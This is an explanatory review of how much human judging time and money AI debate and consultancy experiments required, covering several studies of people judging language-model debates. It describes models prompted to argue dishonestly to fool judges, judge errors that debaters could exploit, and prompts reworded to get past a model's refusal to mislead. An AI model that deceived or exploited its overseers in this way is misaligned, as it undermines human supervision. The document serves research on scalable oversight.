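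That is an upper limit, because another round would not have changed every judge's mind. The analysis covers only the mistakes, not the judges who stopped after one round and were right, so it cannot show how much more often early stopping led to errors or how many unnecessary rounds the rule would add. Still, a round contains about 1,300 characters and takes less than a minute to read, so the extra reading would be worthwhile even if it corrected only a few verdicts. With human debaters, another round would take more effort because both would have to write again.

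More patience from judges would have helped less in consultancies than in debates. In 13 of the 25 mistakes, the judge failed to extract the decisive evidence from a consultant who had a strong incentive to withhold it. Persistent judges sometimes succeeded, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder as consultants become more skilled or the source material gets longer.

### About two person-hours per debate

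Michael and colleagues do not report how long judges took. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) later deposited the debates in the university's data archive, and the description there does not include judging times either.

The only published estimate of the time per debate comes from an online discussion. When habryka (2023) linked to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, in a post titled *Debate helps supervise human experts*, Julian Michael replied that each human debate probably took around two person-hours in total. He gave this as a reason the dataset was small, and added that training, supervising and motivating the participants was also a lot of work. The total presumably covers both debaters and the judge. It is a recollection, not a timed average, and Michael did not say whether it includes reading the story, which he put at about 30 minutes.

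At two hours each, the 154 human debates took about 308 person-hours. This may not include the time spent reading the stories. The debates covered about 54 stories, and usually two or three people read each one so that they could debate several questions about it while the others judged. At half an hour per reading, that would add 54 to 81 hours, although some of this reading was also used for the consultancies. The total may also leave out the feedback forms. With three people in every debate, there were about 460 forms, which would have taken almost 40 hours at five minutes each.

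The judge probably used only a small part of the two hours. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which take roughly four minutes to read, but the judge also had to compare quotations, write comments and settle on probabilities. If all this took 20 minutes, the two debaters would account for the other 100, and the 154 verdicts would represent about 51 hours of judging. The 20 minutes is only an illustration, because the sources give no basis for choosing it over 10 or 40. Counting the full two hours as judging time would almost certainly be a large overestimate.

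None of these figures includes the organisers' time. Over nearly a year, the team built the software, recruited and managed the debaters, and tested rules on themselves. In one version of the rules, the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was, and judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. Letting the judge comment after each round solved this problem. A team repeating the study could reuse the rules and the software, so it would not need another year for each new batch of debates.

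### Replacing the debaters but not the judge

With AI debaters, no person has to read the story or write arguments, which removes most of the labour in these experiments. The judge still has to read the debate, question the debaters and decide.

In this experiment, AI debaters seem to have made more work for the judge. AI debates ran for 3.8 rounds, compared with 2.7 for human debates, and contained about 4,500 characters, over a quarter more. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new evidence per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, against 3% for people. Judges tried to get more from it by asking for bulleted lists or threatening to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations. Judges were right 78% of the time, somewhat less often than with human debaters, though the difference was not significant.

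GPT-4 was a poor debater, and a model that argued as well as the students might let judges decide in as few rounds. But it would also have to argue well for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 acted as a dishonest consultant and 74% when it was honest, because it defended false answers so badly that judges could tell it was lying. A later project at the same university had similar trouble. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes experiments in which people who could not program judged arguments between language models about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Human debaters are expensive, but they could argue for wrong answers well enough to test the judge seriously.

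Once models can debate well, they can produce transcripts much faster than people can read them, and judging becomes the main human work. Each verdict still takes a person some minutes of attention. Michael and colleagues therefore planned to train a machine judge on human verdicts and let it decide most of the debates used in training.

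## Paid annotators judging debates between language models

When language models do the debating, judges do most of the human work in an experiment. Khan and colleagues paid annotators from Pareto, a company that recruits by referral, $35 an hour to judge debates. The annotators made 6,476 judgments over about three months in the winter of 2023–24, almost sixteen times as many as the participants at New York University made in seven months. Unlike the crowdworkers in the earlier studies, these judges earned nothing extra by finishing quickly and could not open the story.

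### What the judges read and wrote

In the final test, the debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate had three rounds, in which the debaters opened, criticised each other and answered the criticism. The debaters were told to write about 100 words per argument and kept close to that, so although transcripts could run to 900 words, a typical one probably had around 600 and takes two or three minutes to read once.

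Judges saw the question, the two answers and the transcript, with genuine quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow. They then divided their confidence between the answers in steps of 5%, with at most 95% on either one. They could not enter 50%, so they had to favour one side. They also had to explain each decision in writing. After the training phase, they no longer learned whether they had been right, because Khan and colleagues wanted to limit how much judges improved during the experiment.

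Debate and consultancy each had a static and an interactive version, making four conditions. In the interactive versions, the judge could comment after the first and second rounds. In static consultancy, GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant in the judge's place, and the human judge read the finished exchange.

All judges answered the same questions, but the experimenters rotated the conditions. One judge might answer a question after a static debate while another answered it after an interactive consultancy, and they would swap conditions on the next question. The experimenters could then compare all four conditions on the same questions without showing anyone a story twice. They also generated a new transcript for every judgment, so two judges who read a static debate on the same question saw different arguments. An unlucky choice of quotations in one debate did not affect the other judge.

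### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues began with 30 fluent English speakers whom Pareto had vetted for general reasoning. In the first week, each of them judged 24 easy practice questions about articles from the online magazine Slate, six in each condition, and saw the right answer after every decision. In the second week, they each judged another 24 questions, which were hard ones about science fiction stories like those in the main experiments, and received no feedback.

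To choose the best judges, Khan and colleagues measured how often each person agreed with the group's consensus and rated everyone's explanations high, medium or low. They didn't mark the second week's answers for correctness, because debate is supposed to work on questions for which nobody has an answer key. They dismissed the bottom quarter on agreement and anyone with a low rating, which left 21 of the 30 judges. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so at most two of the nine dismissed can have failed on their explanations alone.

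Agreement with the consensus can substitute for accuracy if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose the consensus is right on 95% of questions. A judge who is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the group's, will agree with the consensus on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of them. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree on 68%. The better judge therefore scores higher, even though nobody has checked the answers. When Khan and colleagues later checked the screening results against the answers, the workers ranked very similarly on agreement and accuracy.

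The method fails when most judges fall for the same trick, because it then penalises the few who see through it. That was not a serious problem here, but it could become one if debaters were trained on the verdicts, since training would reward tricks that work on most judges. The test also had only 24 questions. A judge who is right 85% of the time in the long run will often score seven percentage points higher or lower on a test that short, so the screening could identify weak judges but not reliably rank the good ones.

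Getting judges to report sensible confidence levels took extra work. During training, Khan and colleagues showed them a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many concluded that they should claim maximum confidence every time. The experimenters removed the score and instead paid the judges to spend one to two hours on an online calibration game. In the later experiments, judges of debates were, if anything, underconfident.

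### Where the judgments went

The final test accounts for only about a seventh of the judgments.

| Stage | Judgments | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training (30 people × 24) | 720 | 11% |
| Screening (30 people × 24) | 720 | 11% |
| Seven experiments to refine the design | 2,362 | 36% |
| Final test | 953 | 15% |
| Baseline without a transcript | 480 | 7% |
| Experiment with weaker debaters | 519 | 8% |
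| Not itemised | 722 | 11% |
| Total | 6,476 | 100% |

The figures for training and screening assume that all 30 people finished both weeks. The last four experimental rows before the total cover the ten dated experiments in the list, which come to 4,314 judgments, plus a remainder that Khan and colleagues do not break down.

The seven design experiments took five weeks. The first tested the setup with an older version of GPT-4, and later ones tried GPT-4 Turbo, new prompts and different ways of selecting persuasive arguments. The sixth gave consultants twice as many words per argument as debaters, to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate had done better. Debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that compared them, and judges of static debates were right 86% to 92% of the time.

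One of these experiments compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, so judges read about 570 words per debate in one case and almost 2,000 in the other. Since accuracy in static debate stayed within a range of six points across all the experiments, more than tripling the reading cannot have helped much. The judges might have expected it to help more. In a survey that 16 of them answered shortly before, nine said longer arguments were easier to judge and seven wanted more than three rounds. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

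This much preparation is not surprising for a new design, and another team could reuse the prompts and software. But a budget based only on the size of the final test would be too small by a factor of almost seven.

### Nine to fourteen minutes per judgment

Khan and colleagues report that annotators spent "over a thousand hours" providing judgments. They do not report the time per judgment, so it has to be estimated by dividing the hours by the number of judgments. The estimate depends on which judgments the hours cover.

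If the thousand hours (60,000 minutes) cover all 6,476 judgments, each judgment took a little over nine minutes on average. If they cover only the 4,314 judgments in the ten listed experiments, the average is almost 14 minutes. Both averages would be higher if the true total was well above a thousand hours.

It is also unclear whether these hours cover only time spent judging or all paid time. The wording suggests judging, but the round figure could easily come from invoices. Paid time would include the calibration game, which took 21 to 42 hours for the whole group, as well as waiting for the software, and perhaps breaks, reading instructions and technical problems. In interactive conditions, the software usually took 30 to 60 seconds to generate each new round, so a judge waited one to two minutes per debate.

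The average also combines very different tasks. In the 480 baseline judgments, the judge saw a question and two answers but no transcript. If each of those took a minute, the rest averaged about 10 minutes by the first calculation and 15 to 16 by the second. Interactive judgments presumably took longer than static ones because the judge had to write comments and wait for replies.

The published material does not seem to include measured judging times. UCL DARK's *LLM Debate*, the code and data released with the study, describes files that contain the question, the two answers, the transcript and the verdict, but no field for time. The website where people judged the debates used a separate database, which may have recorded when they opened and submitted each case.

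Nine to 14 minutes is still a plausible range, because it leaves at least six minutes after a first reading to compare quotations, reread doubtful passages and write an explanation. It is also nine to 14 times as long as the crowdworkers took in the single-turn study, although the transcript was only three or four times as long as the two arguments they saw.

At $35 an hour, a thousand hours cost $35,000 before Pareto's fees. That comes to $5.40 per judgment if the hours cover every judgment, or $8.10 if they cover only those in the ten experiments. A crowdworker's judgment cost about 44 cents. The 953 judgments in the final test would have taken 150 to 220 hours and cost $5,000 to $8,000.

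The judging was part-time work. Divided among the 21 judges who stayed, a thousand hours is 48 hours each, or about four hours a week over three months. Khan and colleagues gave the judges four weeks for the 47 questions in the final test, which at 14 minutes each is less than three hours a week. They could have collected the same judgments much faster if the judges had worked more hours a week.

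### Accuracy and the value of asking questions

Judges in the final test were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw no transcript were right 60% of the time, which suggests that some wrong answers looked wrong even without the story. That baseline came from a separate set of 24 questions, so comparing it with either result is less exact than comparing debate with consultancy.

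Debate's advantage was clear in the static conditions (*p* = 0.001) and just significant in the interactive ones (*p* = 0.048). The earlier study at New York University found no such advantage with GPT-4 debating. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, selected its most persuasive arguments and filtered out ambiguous questions more strictly, any of which could explain the difference.

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever remains unclear. With roughly 240 judgments in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of five points. Still, nothing in the results suggests that interaction is worth the minute or two of waiting and the effort of writing two comments.

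In an early trial at New York University, judges who couldn't speak sometimes ended up with basic misunderstandings. In the main study there, judges could comment but tended to end debates too early. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds partly to avoid this. Both sides can then always answer each other, which may have removed much of the need for a judge to intervene. If so, static debate, in which judges only read finished transcripts, is the better choice for collecting many judgments, because judges can do the reading whenever they like.

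Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts and explanations for all 161 wrong judgments in the final test. A wrong judgment could have several causes, and these were the most common ones in debates:

| Cause | Share of wrong judgments in debates |
|---|---:|
| Honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% |
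| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Right answer required a large inference | 14% |
| Debate was confusing even for an attentive judge | 9% |

Another 4% of the errors were accidents in which the judge's explanation supported one answer but the judge chose the other. If judges had paid perfect attention and avoided every accident and misreading, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 91%. Spending twice as long on each debate would therefore have added at most a few percentage points.

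Better debaters would probably have helped more. When Khan and colleagues used weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. In 74% of the wrong judgments in consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and patience alone may not solve that.

### More reliable labels from the same judges

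A 12% error rate matters little when comparing debate with consultancy, but it is high for labels used to train a model. Khan and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it.

Discarding judgments in which the judge was unsure takes less effort. In static debate, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of these. This method requires no extra reading, but about a third of the work produces no label. The judging time per retained label is therefore 14 minutes (9.3 ÷ 0.65) at the low estimate and 21 minutes at the high one.

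The discarded judgments still had some value, since judges must have been right on about 77% of them for overall accuracy to be 88%. This discarded third was weighted toward questions that people find hard to judge. A model that learned only from confident verdicts would see few of those questions, where it most needs correction.

The other way is to pool several people's judgments of the same question. A simple majority vote improved accuracy, but the best rules took confidence into account. One adds up all the judges' confidence in each answer. If two judges favour answer A at 55% and a third favours B at 95%, A totals 115 and B totals 185, so B wins although most judges chose A. With such rules, pooling up to six judgments raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

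A label pooled from six judgments takes an estimated 56 to 83 minutes of human attention and costs $32 to $49 in wages. The final test had 953 judgments on 47 questions in four conditions, an average of about five per question in each condition. Where a question had fewer than six, Khan and colleagues used all of them. The 98% is therefore based on about five judgments per question, or 46 to 70 minutes of judging.

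| Rule | Share of questions labelled | Accuracy | Judging minutes per label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One judgment | 100% | 88% | 9–14 |
| One judgment, kept at 75% confidence or more | 65% | 94% | 14–21 |
| Six judgments pooled | 100% | 95–98% | 56–83 |

The 98% figure is uncertain. It reflects one wrong label among 47, and with so few questions the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Khan and colleagues also compared several pooling rules on the same data, and 98% is the best result.

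We would expect a large gain from pooling judges' votes if their errors were mostly independent. If five judges are each right 88% of the time and err independently, the majority is right almost 99% of the time. Three such judges would reach 96%, at half the price of six. Giving each judge a new transcript probably helped, because pooling then corrected not only for careless judges but also for debaters who missed the best quotation in one debate and found it in another.

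Khan and colleagues do not establish whether more of the gain comes from averaging over judges or from averaging over debates. If it comes mostly from averaging over judges, getting the same accuracy requires paying several people. But a better debater that always finds the decisive passage would give the same accuracy with one judge if most of the gain comes from averaging over debates.

The two methods can also be combined. Suppose one person judges each question, and five more judge it only if the first is less than 75% confident. The first judge is below that threshold 35% of the time, so the average is 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.75 judgments per question, or 25 to 38 minutes. Accuracy could not exceed about 96%, because nobody would review the first judge's confident mistakes. Nobody has reported trying this, but it would produce more than twice as many labels per hour as pooling judgments on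 every question.

### Two hundred questions

The supply of suitable questions, as well as money, limited the number of judgments. Khan and colleagues accepted a question only if everyone who had read the story without a time limit answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and if fewer than half of the readers under time pressure got it right. They then removed by hand any remaining questions that made no sense with only two answers, such as those where one option was "all of the above". They allowed one question per story, which left 200.

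Every experiment permanently used up part of this supply. The seven design experiments are listed with 144 questions in total, and the final test had 47. A larger final test would therefore have left fewer questions for the design experiments. Experiments with machine judges could reuse questions, because a model retains nothing from earlier experiments. For those, Khan and colleagues repeatedly used the same sets of 291 and 400 questions, with up to five questions per story.

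The question counts for the ten experiments add up to 247, more than the pool contained, so some experiments may have shared questions. The second and third experiments began a day apart, and each has about half the judgments that 21 people would give on 16 questions, so they may have split one batch between them. The baseline without transcripts revealed nothing about any story, so its questions could also have been used in other experiments. Even with this overlap, the judges had encountered nearly every suitable story by the end of January.

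New judges could start again with all 200 questions, but each would first need training and screening. At the same pass rate, 30 recruits would make 1,440 judgments in those two weeks and yield 21 judges, or about 69 judgments for each person who passed. Each new judge could then make at most 200 more, so about a quarter of all judgments would come from training and screening, even if none of the judges left.

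If judges decided one question per story, with six judgments on each question, the result would be 200 reliable labels, however many people took part. Having different judges decide different questions about the same story would raise that number towards the 1,929 hard questions in the collection. Six judgments on every hard question would take almost 60 judges, and some of the questions would fail the stricter filter.

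Before settling on stories, Khan and colleagues held debates on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On nine of them, the judge did worse after reading a debate than a single model did without one. On many tests, the debater with the wrong answer had little to say and often conceded. Those concessions make the judge look very accurate without testing whether debate can expose a competent liar. Stories work better because a long story nearly always contains some quotation that seems to support the wrong answer.

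### Non-programmers judging arguments about code

In pilot debates about code, researchers at New York University tried to replace hidden stories with a gap in expertise, like the one there would be between people and a far more capable AI system. The judges, who could not program, saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. They could read all of it and search the web, but they depended on the debaters to explain the code.

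This design would also have eased the supply problem. Hearing two models argue about one function does not reveal the answer for the next, so a judge could decide any number of questions, at least until they had learned to program from the debates.

The researchers hired five people who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues and needed little new instruction. In each of two pilots, every judge decided two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, for a total of 20 judgments per pilot and 40 in all. The team counted turns, searches and websites visited but did not publish judging times. At nine to 14 minutes per judgment and $35 an hour, the 40 judgments would take six to nine hours and cost $220 to $330. Judging code probably takes longer than judging a story, but even at an hour per judgment the wages would come to only $1,400, so most of the cost must have been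 the researchers' own time.

Much of that time went into getting the models to lie well. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo on simple programming problems. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team deleted every such hint. They also gave the debaters a record of what the code did at each step. For the dishonest side, another copy of the model altered this record to fit the wrong output. The models still made obvious mistakes.

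Even a consultant with no opponent usually failed to fool the judges. The team took this as a sign that the experiment was not a valid test, since it can't show the value of debate if judges already catch a dishonest model arguing alone. On harder questions, the honest side also made too many mistakes. The researchers dropped the design but did not count the outcome as evidence against debate. They thought the experiment might be possible with a model that had no safety training against deception.

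The judges opened fewer than one website per session on average, even though looking up the disputed command is an obvious way to check two contradictory explanations. Perhaps they saw no need to because the dishonest arguments were so weak.

Forty judgments were enough to make this decision because the failure was so obvious. Only about ten of them could have involved a dishonest consultant, far too few to estimate accuracy but enough to notice that the liars were not persuasive. A team that runs such a check first can avoid spending a thousand hours on an experiment that was bound to fail.

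Later experiments on code have used language models as judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate improved the labels for code and logic problems in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Elasky and Nakasako found that selecting the best of four speeches helped debate in particular on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. They suggest that training the debaters might help further.

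## Studies with hundreds of judges who each decide a few cases

The 21 annotators whom Khan and colleagues kept gave nearly 300 judgments each, counting their training. Researchers have also recruited many people and asked each for only one judgment or a handful, mainly to study judges who already believe one of the answers.

Many people already have opinions about vaccines and climate change, but judges have none about the plot of a story they have never read. A judge who begins with a false belief may discount the honest debater's evidence, and a debater rewarded for winning could learn to tell such judges what they want to hear.

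### Why each person judges so little

Judging one debate can affect how a person judges the next. Someone who reads a debate about face masks may change their view of masks, and perhaps of the pandemic in general, before judging a second debate. They may also pick up habits, such as distrusting confident debaters after one has fooled them. Using a new story each time prevents judges from carrying over knowledge of the plot, but not habits. Having each person judge only one debate prevents both.

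Using many judges also makes the results more statistically reliable. If ten people make a hundred judgments and five of the people are sceptics, the study compares only five sceptics with five others, and one careless person can distort the result. A standard approximation is that *n* judgments, with *m* from each person, are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred judgments from ten people are equivalent to about 53 judgments from 53 different people.

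The drawback is that every new participant has to read the instructions, give consent and answer questions about their beliefs. If this takes five minutes and judging a debate takes six, a person who judges one debate spends 11 minutes on it, while a person who judges ten spends 6.5 minutes per debate. But with ρ at 0.1, each of those ten judgments is worth only 0.53 of an independent one, so an independent judgment takes over 12 minutes. The most efficient number under these assumptions is about three debates per person, which takes a little over nine minutes per independent judgment. If every judge first needed two hours of training, the most efficient number would be about 13. This is why experiments with many judges usually skip training.

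### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims that people often have strong views about. For the COVID-19 part, they screened 650 people in the United States and selected 68 judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about topics such as the virus's origin and whether vaccines work. The judges discussed factual claims with either two copies of GPT-4o acting as opposing debaters or one acting as a consultant.

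The 448 debates and 448 consultancies lasted about 11 minutes each, or some 164 hours in total. The time per case is similar to the nine to 14 minutes estimated for Khan and colleagues' annotators. The averages of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per judge imply that all 68 people judged consultancies and about 51 of them also judged debates. Each judge decided far fewer cases than a paid annotator, but enough for one case to influence the next. For screening, nearly ten people answered questions about their beliefs for every one who judged. If each person took only three minutes, screening would have added more than 30 hours.

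Judges of COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, about ten percentage points more often than after a consultancy. That difference would have a margin of error of about six points if all the judgments were independent, but the true margin is probably wider because the same people judged repeatedly. The final version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so the gain on climate was presumably close to four.

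Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among sceptics. Both groups were almost equally accurate in debates, at around 70%, so the difference came from the consultancies. It doesn't necessarily mean that debate works better on people who already accept the scientific consensus. In consultancies, the odds that a mainstream judge was right were 0.70 times a sceptic's odds. With an average accuracy of about 60%, this corresponds to roughly 56% for mainstream judges and 64% for sceptics.

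One possible explanation is that mainstream judges more readily trusted a single AI adviser, including when it was wrong. The experiment was too small to establish this. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs and got *p* = 0.13, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. About 900 judgments are plenty for comparing debate with consultancy, but comparing two groups of judges reliably depends largely on the number of judges, and there were only 68.

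Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same cases. In one version, they gave it a description of a human participant, including age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With this description, GPT-4o was right in up to 78.5% of debates, more often than the people were. But the description didn't help it predict their verdicts: it agreed with the human judge in 66% of debates with the description and 68% without it. Two judges with these accuracies would agree in about 61% of debates if their mistakes were unrelated. So a model can judge more accurately than people and still predict a particular person's verdicts poorly, which is a problem if researchers want to use its verdicts in place of human ones.

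### One debate per person

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each participant judge only one case. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image biological molecules. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

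A participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. Carro and colleagues call participants who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous". The participant then chose between two specific statements about the same topic. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the technology was not viable. The participant also gave a confidence level from 0 to 100.

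Participants then read a static debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debate had three rounds with at most 100 words per turn, so it was at most 600 words long. After an attention check, participants chose between the specific statements again. Because everyone answered before and after the debate, each person served as their own baseline.

There were five experiments. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single AI expert. In one of the debate conditions, the final question was about a different pair of statements on the same topic. In two others, participants then discussed the case in a chat room with other people or with two language models.

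| Condition | People | Average pay per hour | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | 80 | £11.48 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | £16.93 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | £19.63 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | £17.50 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | £10.40 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

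These groups total 493 people, 14 fewer than the 507 that Carro and colleagues report. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and left more than a quarter out of the results. They excluded people who failed the attention check or finished suspiciously fast. When one belief group was much larger than the other, they also removed some of its members at random. The starting accuracy of around 50% is therefore partly a result of the design and does not show how much the public knows.

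The paper reports hourly pay but not how long participants took. If we assume, for illustration, that a session with one debate lasted ten minutes, the 507 judgments would represent about 85 hours, or 115 including the excluded participants. Reading 600 words takes less than three minutes, which would leave time for the instructions and the other questions. The people who joined discussions would have needed longer.

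### How much the debates helped

In the main debate condition, the number of people with the right answer rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. Nineteen people corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer. The increase is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (*p* = 0.028), but it depends on the 23 people who changed their minds.

Participants in the two discussion conditions also read a debate alone and answered again before entering the chat room, so the same experiment was in effect run three times. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the main condition and by 11 and 4 points in the discussion conditions. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48% to 59%. After reading the debate, 58 people switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a net gain of about ten points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 16. This is a better estimate than the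 16 points from the main condition alone.

In the consultancies, each person heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong statement half the time. The expert was quite persuasive, and 43% of people changed their minds, compared with 25% in the main debate condition. But 16 people corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer, so people were no more accurate overall, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

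It is harder to say how much better debate is than consultancy. Carro and colleagues show that debate improved on people's first answers and that consultancy had no clear effect, but these two findings don't establish that debate is better than consultancy. The three debate groups combined improved by 13 points more than the consultancy group, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 28. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 80 people in the consultancy condition, so a direct comparison needs more people there.

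Judges with false general beliefs improved most. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of grounded judges rose from 62% to 70%. These figures compare answers before and after debate, whereas Rahman and colleagues, who seemed to find the opposite, compared debate with consultancy. In the later study, debate's advantage over consultancy was practically the same for both groups, at 12 points for grounded judges and 10 for those with false beliefs. Neither study had enough judges to show that debate helps one group more than the other.

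Even after a debate, most judges who held a false general belief still chose the false statement. Carro and colleagues had written the false statements to fit those beliefs. For example, a participant who thought supersonic aircraft had never worked would have had to give up that belief to accept the true statement that the United States banned them.

The condition with a related final question tests whether such a change extends to other questions. After a debate about American policy, for example, a participant might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People were right 58% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn transfers to related questions, but with 89 people, the result is also compatible with guessing. If the transfer is real,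 it supports the decision to let each person judge only once, because someone who judged several debates about supersonic aircraft would use what they learned from the first in all the others.

### Three people for one verdict

Several researchers have suggested using juries to defend against judge hacking, in which debaters win by exploiting a judge's errors. To see what a jury might add, Carro and colleagues took their existing data, put people who had separately judged the same debate into groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted.

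Under simple majority voting, the 72 groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, or from 33 groups to 47. Each verdict used three people, or about four counting those who were recruited and then excluded. The groups included only 216 of the 324 people who had judged a suitable debate, presumably because the rest could not be matched with two others. A study that planned for groups could avoid this loss.

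The groups improved by 19 points although their members improved by only 13, which is about what one would expect from majority voting. If three people are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This gives 45.5% when each person is right 47% of the time, and 64.8% when each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong, so raising individual accuracy from just below half to well above it raises group accuracy by more.

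Pooling votes can make a group less accurate when its judges share a false belief. Half of the 72 groups had a majority of erroneous judges. With weighted voting, these groups were right 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 86% for groups with a grounded majority. Adding more judges like them would not have helped, because when judges are wrong more often than not, a larger group's majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. Pooling worked for Khan and colleagues partly because their judges were usually right individually.

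Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. In the human discussions, two to four people chatted for three to ten minutes, with a researcher coordinating. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussions also have to be scheduled, and some of the extra pay was meant to get people to turn up on time. Voting needs no scheduling or coordinator, so on this evidence it is the better way to use several judges.

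### Seventy-five thousand machine judgments

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models, about 150 for every human decision. People taking ten minutes per decision would have needed 12,500 hours to make as many. Using models let the team run over 40 experiments, with different judges, panel sizes and voting rules, whereas they ran five with people.

All of these decisions were about the same 100 questions. Each question received about 750 of them, compared with about five human decisions. The extra decisions let the team compare many versions of the procedure, but not test debate on a wider range of questions.

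The models responded to debates differently from people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve because they already knew most of the facts. They also remained much more accurate than the people, so readers could easily get the wrong impression from the paper's title about whether people or these models judged better.

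To make the starting points more similar, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, whereas people with false beliefs went from 20% to 44%. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have treated these instructions as contradictory. A model told to believe something is evidently not a reliable substitute for a person who believes it, so only the paper's 507 human decisions show how people respond.

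### Help that falls short of a debate

A debate requires two debaters and several rounds of reading, and something simpler might help judges as much. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) began with an experiment in which 192 people from Prolific each answered four difficult questions, giving 768 answers in total. The questions were about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering, and half also saw a short argument written by the model for each of the two possible answers.

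Participants were right 73% of the time with these one-turn debates and 69% without them. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. A judge cannot succeed by always trusting the AI in a standard debate or consultancy experiment, where each side is equally likely to be wrong. An overseer of a real AI system may well be tempted to accept every answer, because the system will usually be right.

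For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues used fewer but more committed participants. They hired 106 freelancers on Upwork at higher rates and had each answer 48 questions over several weeks, for a total of 5,088 answers. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4 and could check it online. Half of them also received questions from the model meant to guide their research. This guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong.

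This kind of help was still ineffective when participants had more time and were more motivated. As in the 2022 crowdworker studies, a single round of arguments without replies made little difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that they did not test multi-turn debates, in which an opponent has a reason to attack a false claim that the judge is inclined to believe.

### What is lost without training

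After a debate, Carro and colleagues' participants were right 59% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained annotators in Khan and colleagues' final test. Their gain over people who saw no transcript was also smaller, about ten percentage points compared with 28. The participants' lack of practice is only one possible reason for these differences.

Half of the participants in the later study began with a false belief about the topic, and they had no verified quotations to rely on. In the debate about American policy, one debater wrote that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly at supersonic speeds for commercial use. The judge had to decide which claim was more plausible without any source. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and the low accuracy before the debates suggests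 that most complied, at least at first.

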